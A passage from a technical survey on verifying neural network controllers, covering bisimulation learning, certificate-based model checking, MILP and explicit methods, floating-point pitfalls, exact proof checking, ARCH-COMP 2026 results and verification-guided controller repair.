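BDDs are faster on the smallest system. The new method is much faster on the larger ones, because finer time steps add states but hardly any new classes. It works well when nothing observable changes for long stretches. IC3 handles finer time steps poorly because it has to search more steps ahead.

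The results are closer for programs that may run forever. One example repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two numbers from the larger until they are equal. Ultimate, a program verifier, took 1.6 seconds to prove that the program ends for a restricted set of inputs, and 0.4 seconds to find a case where the unrestricted version doesn't end. Bisimulation learning took 0.6 seconds and returned the exact set of inputs for which the program ends, while nuXmv timed out on both versions. On another program, nuXmv found an endless run in less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for bisimulation learning.

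The 2024 method handles only deterministic systems. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems where each state can have several successors, up to a fixed maximum. This still excludes the tank, whose inflow can take infinitely many values. The paper reports that the extended method performs about as well as established tools on LTL, and better on logics that can also express that a property holds on some run, not only on every run.

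None of these systems contains a neural controller, and neither do the C programs on which Rosarius and colleagues tested MoAT or the hardware circuits for which Giacobbe and colleagues developed their neural certificates. The advantage of a small abstraction should carry over to neural controllers, but the running times may not. Each SMT query refers to the next state, which in a neural closed loop depends on the network's output, so the solver would have to determine which neurons are active, as a MILP solver does.

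### Certificates inside a symbolic model checker

Another combination starts with the certificates from the earlier sections and uses a model checker for the temporal logic. *VeriLHyS* (Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri) applies it to hybrid automata, which switch between modes and follow a different differential equation in each. An example is a vehicle that overtakes another in several phases.

VeriLHyS searches for barrier functions and for functions that decrease over time, similar to ranking functions. It also computes sets containing all states the system can reach in a limited period. It then translates each result into an LTL formula about a few regions of the state space. For example, if a function keeps decreasing in region Z while the system is in mode q, the formula means that any run staying in q eventually leaves Z and never returns. Finally, nuXmv checks whether these formulas,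 together with a coarse finite model of the system, imply the requirement.

The same idea fixes the tank's grid. With cells 0.5 wide, the only loop above level 3 is the false one on the cell from 3 to 3.5. The ranking function V(x) = x shows that every run eventually leaves this cell for good. Adding this fact as a formula removes the loop, and the 20-cell grid is then enough to prove ◇□(x ≤ 3).

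In the largest reported run, Battista and colleagues proved that an object moving through a plane divided into 25 modes returns to a certain region again and again. They supplied 14 regions by hand, and the tool worked with 37 regions and 222 formulas in total. Finding the decreasing functions took 6 seconds and computing the reachable sets took 22, but the final model checking took 23,915 of the run's 24,459 seconds. The long formulas derived from the reachable sets are a likely cause, since running time across the benchmarks depended more on the formulas than on the number of regions.

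VeriLHyS returns "true" or "unknown" and never produces a counterexample. The paper reports only the successful runs, though the project's website also lists the failures. The paper's benchmarks have up to ten variables and include no neural controllers. A ReLU controller could be written as a hybrid automaton with one mode per activation region, but even a modest network may have thousands of regions.

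### Comparing the three routes

None of these studies applies all three methods to the same neural controller. The published times come from different systems, machines and specifications, so they don't show which method is fastest. The requirements of each method are a better basis for choosing between them.

Explicit model checking suits states made up of integers with small ranges. Linear programming suits real-valued states and disturbances that can take any value in an interval. Symbolic model checking works best on modes, flags and counters, and needs predicates or learned classes to handle real numbers. COOL-MC in its current form can't handle controllers with memory, whereas a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can treat the memory as additional real variables.

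**Size of the network.** COOL-MC, an explicit model checker, handled 2,048 neurons in the bridge study because it only ran the network. A MILP or SMT solver may have to consider both the active and inactive states of every ReLU that can switch. Explicit model checking works the same way if the network uses smooth functions instead of ReLUs, but MILP and SMT solvers need enclosures (upper and lower bounds) for those functions.

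Once an explicit model checker has listed the states, checking a long horizon takes little extra computation. Gross used the platelet controller's small Markov chain to compute that the controller takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps on average before it first orders exactly 19 units. A MILP for that many steps is infeasible, since ten steps of Lunar Lander took Hosseini and colleagues up to 553 seconds. Invariants and ranking functions remove the dependence on horizon length, if a suitable one can be found.

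A checker with a complete list of states can handle any LTL formula. The COOL-MC studies use only "eventually" and "until", with and without time limits. MILPs can handle every formula with a time limit. For formulas without a time limit, linear programs need a certificate, and the search for one may fail even when the formula is true. Learned classes work for every formula that doesn't use "next".

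A counterexample found by solving a MILP or enumerating exact states is a real run of the model. One found in an abstraction built from grid cells or predicates may not match any real run, so one has to replay it on the original system to check. A failed search for a certificate gives no counterexample.

Only explicit model checking computes the actual probability that a specification holds, and it needs a known distribution for every random quantity. Supermartingales give a lower bound on this probability or prove that it is 1, sometimes using only the mean of a disturbance. The symbolic methods described here give a yes-or-no answer.

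Each method takes modelling effort because the user has to simplify something. For the platelet model, Gross combined four units into one and capped daily demand at 20 combined units, which slightly distorts the risk of very busy days. A linear encoding needs bounds on every neuron and enclosures for every curved function. Predicate abstraction needs useful predicates, and certificates need a template of the right form.

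The table gives a starting point for common cases.

| Situation | Try first | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number states, known probabilities, no memory | List the reachable states with COOL-MC | The list outgrows the memory: use a coarser model, or look for a supermartingale |
| Real-valued states, ReLU controller, a few steps | Bound propagation, then a MILP for what remains open | Time grows too fast with the steps: look for an invariant or a ranking function |
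| Real-valued states, safety without a time limit | Check a candidate invariant with LPs or a MILP | Too many activation regions: use a barrier function and a verifier based on bounds |
| Real-valued states, liveness without a time limit | Search for a linear ranking function with an LP | No linear function works: use several functions, or cells combined with a ranking function |
| Few variables, a narrow set of starting states, a large or smooth network | Divide the space into cells, pass them to Spot, and run the table instead of the network | A false loop appears: refine the cells there or add a ranking function |
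| Many modes, flags and counters, simple arithmetic | A symbolic model checker such as nuXmv | Large number ranges or long waits: try learned classes |
| Several modes with differential equations, complex LTL formula, no large network | Certificates combined with symbolic checking, as in VeriLHyS | The answer is "unknown": add regions by hand or simplify the formula |
| Real-valued states, random disturbances | Search for a linear supermartingale with an LP | The exact probability matters: divide the space into cells and bound the resulting error |

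## Judging a verdict and acting on it

A claim that a controller is verified rests on a tool's verdict for a particular model, formula and set of starting states. The verdict's implications depend on whether the tool used exact constraints or a relaxation.

| Verdict | Exact constraints | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Every run of the model satisfies the formula, apart from rounding errors | The same |
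| False | Some run of the model violates the formula, apart from rounding errors | A violation is possible, but the reported run may not exist |
| Unknown | The search reached its depth limit or found no certificate | The same, or the bounds were too loose |
| Timeout | Nothing follows about the formula | Nothing follows about the formula |

A search that times out at step 10 may have completed the first nine steps, so it is worth asking for the last completed step. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some questions.

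### Replaying a counterexample

A "false" verdict is the easiest to check, because the solver's solution contains the starting state and every disturbance. The replay takes three steps:

1. Load the network file that the real system uses, in the same number format and preferably on the same hardware.
2. Start the simulator in the reported state and apply the reported disturbances, but let the network compute its own actions.
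3. Compare every state and action with the solver's values, and evaluate the formula on the simulated run.

The tank's five-step counterexample starts at level 10 with an inflow of 0.4 in each step. The replay ends at 3.025, so the violation is real. If a replay differs from the solver's run, the first difference helps locate the error. If the action differs in the same state, the error is probably in the encoding of the network. If the action is the same but the next state differs, the error is probably in the plant model.

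A lasso may return to a state that floating-point numbers cannot represent exactly, such as the weakened pump's level of 10/3. Exact fractions can confirm the return, since 0.7 · 10/3 + 1 = 10/3.

If the plant follows a differential equation, the simulator introduces its own errors. When a randomly simulated run violates the requirement, the tool CORA therefore computes an enclosure of that run to confirm the violation (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

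### When rounding produces a false proof

A "true" verdict comes with no run to replay to check it. LP and MILP solvers usually compute with about 16 digits and treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶.

An error that is harmless in one step can invalidate a proof that covers unlimited time. Suppose a pump removes 0.3999995 per step at every level above 2. With the maximum inflow of 0.4, the level rises by 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step. A solver that checks whether the interval from 0 to 3 is invariant finds a highest next level of 3.0000005, ignores the excess and returns "true", but the tank overflows after 14 million steps.

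In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) turned such errors into attacks. They found inputs that refute a complete verifier's claims that small changes to an input would not change a trained network's answer. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returns wrong results.

Even with careful rounding inside the verifier, a verdict may not hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a verifier may correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network computes in floating point, where the output depends on the precision and the order of the additions. They built networks that detect and exploit these features, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. An ordinary controller is unlikely to contain such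 a detector, but one from an untrusted supplier might.

One response is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight program verifiers on 912 tasks. Without special models of the mathematical functions, ESBMC answered 162 tasks correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly and reported 121 violations that don't exist. PeSCo returned "true" 34 times, 10 of them wrongly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses networks as they run in floating point.

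An easier precaution is to treat the controller's rounding error as a disturbance on its action. For the original tank, the interval from 0 to 3 is still invariant if every action is off by up to 0.1, because the highest next level without errors is 2.9. The interval from 0 to 2.8 has no slack, so it tolerates no error. The assumed error bound still has to be proven for the particular network and hardware.

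### Checking the multipliers as fractions

A small separate program can guard against the solver's own rounding errors. Nonnegative multipliers prove every LP bound, and the program can check them in exact fractions without relying on the solver's arithmetic. It can also represent the network's weights exactly, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction.

Suppose the pump removes two thirds of the excess above level 2, so the next level is x/3 + 4/3 + w, and the claim to check is that the interval from 0 to 2.599 is an invariant. A solver that keeps only three decimals would use the multiplier 0.333 for x ≤ 2.599 and the multiplier 1 for w ≤ 0.4. It would compute a highest next level of 0.865 + 1.333 + 0.4 = 2.598 and return "true".

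An exact checker rejects this proof because 0.333x is not x/3. With the correct multiplier, 1/3, the bound is 2.599/3 + 4/3 + 0.4, which exceeds 2.599 by 1/1500, so the claim is false. A solver that works to 16 digits can make the same mistake when the margin is much smaller.

Rounded multipliers can still prove a claim that has some slack. For the interval from 0 to 2.7, the multiplier 0.333 leaves a remainder of x/3000, which is at most 1/300 because the tank is 10 high. Adding this remainder gives a bound of about 2.636, which is below 2.7.

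A MILP or SMT proof needs more than one list of multipliers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits and has a list of multipliers at each leaf. The checker must confirm every leaf and that the splits cover all cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof grows with the number of splits.

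The verifier Marabou can produce such trees. But according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. The paper recommends writing a precise checker in a functional programming language, which would make it possible to prove the checker itself correct.

In a December 2025 paper, Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers output their multipliers and specifies such a checker, which tests the conditions of Farkas' lemma using fractions. Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities there are.

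The evidence consists of small examples worked by hand, and one of them contains an error that the checker would catch. In that example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − ¾). The example is meant to prove that z₁ + z₂ cannot reach 7/12, using the inequalities x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, z₁ ≤ x₁/4, z₂ ≤ x₂/4 and z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12. The printed multipliers are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which leave −x₁/4 − x₂/4 uncancelled. The multipliers ¼, ¼, 1, 1 and 1 cancel all the variables and give the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12.

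*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), a companion paper, describes a solver that would record a certificate whenever it discards a branch. The solver starts with a relaxation and runs every apparent counterexample through the real network. If a counterexample is false, the solver imposes the exact ReLU constraints on some of the neurons whose relaxed values were wrong. The paper proves the design sound but only outlines the experiments that would test it.

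### From a network check to a proof assistant

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) connects a network check to a machine-checked proof that covers unlimited time. Its controller, a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the controller reads this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then chooses a dose.

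Marabou checks a condition on a single decision. If the current concentration c is at most the safe limit, then c plus the peak concentration that the proposed dose can add must be at most that limit. For a patient with known parameters, this peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear.

An induction proof in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) then shows that the total concentration stays within the limit after any number of doses. The induction relies on each dose reaching its peak before the next is given, so that the concentration from earlier doses is already falling. The specification language Vehicle generates both the Marabou queries and the Rocq statements from the same file, which reduces the risk that they concern different properties.

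The guarantee depends on the assumptions that the body is a single well-mixed compartment with known rates of absorption and elimination, and that the controller receives the true concentration. Rocq also accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a certificate, so an error in Marabou would invalidate the proof.

Marabou also can't handle strict inequalities, which appear when the condition is negated. Sirman and colleagues therefore verify a slightly stronger condition, that the dose is below a small number ε when the concentration is in the top 1% of the permitted range. They count any dose below ε as zero.

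The theorem as printed also omits any drug already in the blood at the start, because its total concentration is only the sum of the doses that the controller gives. The argument can probably be extended to cover this drug, since its concentration only declines.

The theorem covers only overdoses. A controller that always gave a negligible dose would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

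### Errors in the question

A solver can answer correctly and still leave the real system unsafe, if someone gave it the wrong model or formula.

Recorded data can show that the plant model is wrong. Suppose the tank's log shows the level going from 5 to 4.1 in one step. The pump should have removed 1.5, so the inflow must have been 0.6, but the model allows at most 0.4. Unless the sensor was wrong, this one step shows that the proof doesn't cover the real tank.

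A verdict can also depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. In the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues, a pendulum's controller holds each action for 0.05 seconds. CORA and two other tools proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and under this assumption the requirement fails.

Units are also worth checking. The same report describes an aircraft advisory as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is about 460 metres per second, so the intended unit must be feet per minute.

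A model leaves out sensor error if its equations feed the state directly into the network. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by up to e, the pump may remove only 0.5·ReLU(x − e − 2), and the highest next level from level 3 is 2.9 + 0.5e. The interval from 0 to 3 is then an invariant only if e is at most 0.2, so a proof that ignores sensor error does not show that a tank whose sensor can be wrong by 0.3 stays in that interval.

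A formula can also hold vacuously, as when its condition is never met. "Whenever the level exceeds 10, it eventually falls to 3" is true of the original tank because the level never exceeds 10. To detect this, a user can replace the second half of the formula with something impossible. If the verdict is still "true", the first half never occurs.

Constraints can cause the same problem. The big-M encoding needs bounds on the level, which an engineer might supply by limiting every level to 10. The program then excludes exactly the runs that overflow, and returns "true" even for the worn pump that lets the tank overflow after 37 steps. Breaking the controller on purpose is a good test for this. With the pump switched off, the tank can overflow within 18 steps from level 3, so a "true" verdict there would mean the encoding has excluded the violations.

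Finally, the set of starting states may be too small. This shows when the real system's recorded starting states often lie outside it. CORA verified a cart-pole benchmark only after shrinking the range of each of its four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach, another of the four tools, proved that a quadrotor met its requirement with the ranges of six variables cut to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

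### What closed-loop tools handled in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report on ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that gives a fairly current picture of these tools. In 2026, four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on the same hardware. The benchmark networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. All four tools compute enclosures of the reachable states rather than exact MILP solutions.

The table shows some of the results, with times in seconds for proofs that cover the full starting set. The fourth tool, immrax, attempted only five benchmarks and is left out because it makes a different assumption about timing.

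| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | smaller set only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result | smaller set only |
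| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | smaller set only | unknown | no result |

No tool settled the docking or cart-pole benchmark for its full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and each of its 500 steps can enlarge the enclosure.

At least one tool settled each of the other ten benchmarks. For aircraft collision avoidance, however, the tools used a fixed rule to choose the pilot's acceleration at each step, whereas the specification lets the pilot choose among several.

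CORA failed on TORA in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues but took only nine seconds here, where its developers had tuned its parameters for each benchmark. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time on TORA fell from 232 to 66 seconds.

These tasks cover only a small part of LTL. Each one requires the system to stay in a set, avoid a set, or be in a set during a given period. All have a time limit, and none nests "always" and "eventually". The controllers have no memory. The requirements don't yet have a standard file format, and the organisers currently distribute them as plain text.

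### After a failed verification

If the replay confirms a violation, the controller has to change, or its operators have to restrict where they use it. If the verdict is "unknown" or the replay doesn't confirm the reported violation, tighter bounds or splitting the starting set into smaller pieces may be enough to settle whether the controller meets the requirement. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes to prove the requirement. Splitting works best when only a few variables have wide ranges.

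Retraining can make a controller easier to verify. One ARCH-COMP benchmark compares two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and the second was trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

Retraining after a failure can introduce new failures elsewhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained five unsafe cruise controllers for another 200,000 steps with a method that rewards meeting the requirement. None became completely safe, even in simulation.

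Their own method, ReachECO, changes only selected actions. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. The procedure works as follows:

1. Compute enclosures of the reachable states step by step until one of them may lead to a violation.
2. Search for other actions in that cell that avoid the violation.
3. If there are none, as for a car that is already too fast to stop, go back one step and look for an action there that keeps the car safe for one step longer.
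4. Use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, staying close to the original controller.
5. Verify again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The repaired controller comes with a safety proof, for a fixed number of steps or for unlimited time. If the search covers all available actions, ReachECO finds a repair whenever one exists and the enclosures are tight enough to verify it. Otherwise it may return "unknown".

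ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, verification and repair took about 2 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for fine-tuning the same kind of controller. When the method had to find this set itself, with full braking as the only alternative action, it took 19 seconds. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

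A car controller in the same study was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. The simulations had almost never visited some of these cells, so the repair may have removed a rare danger or only compensated for a loose enclosure.

Repairs to ReLU networks are harder to guarantee. Kresse and colleagues also tried a patching method on a ReLU cruise controller. The patch added 2,350 parameters, and they couldn't certify the patched network because the verifier didn't support its structure.

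### A checklist for a claimed verification

1. Confirm that the verified network file is identical to the deployed one, and repeat the verification after every change.
2. Write down the formula, the number of steps and the starting states, and compare the starting states with recorded ones.
3. Find out whether the method was exact or relaxed. Replay every counterexample.
4. Ask how much slack the proof has, and compare it with the solver's tolerance and the controller's rounding error.
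5. Ask for the multipliers and the case splits, and check them in exact arithmetic.
6. Test the plant model against logs, including timing, units and sensor errors.
7. Break the controller on purpose and make sure that the verdict changes to "false".
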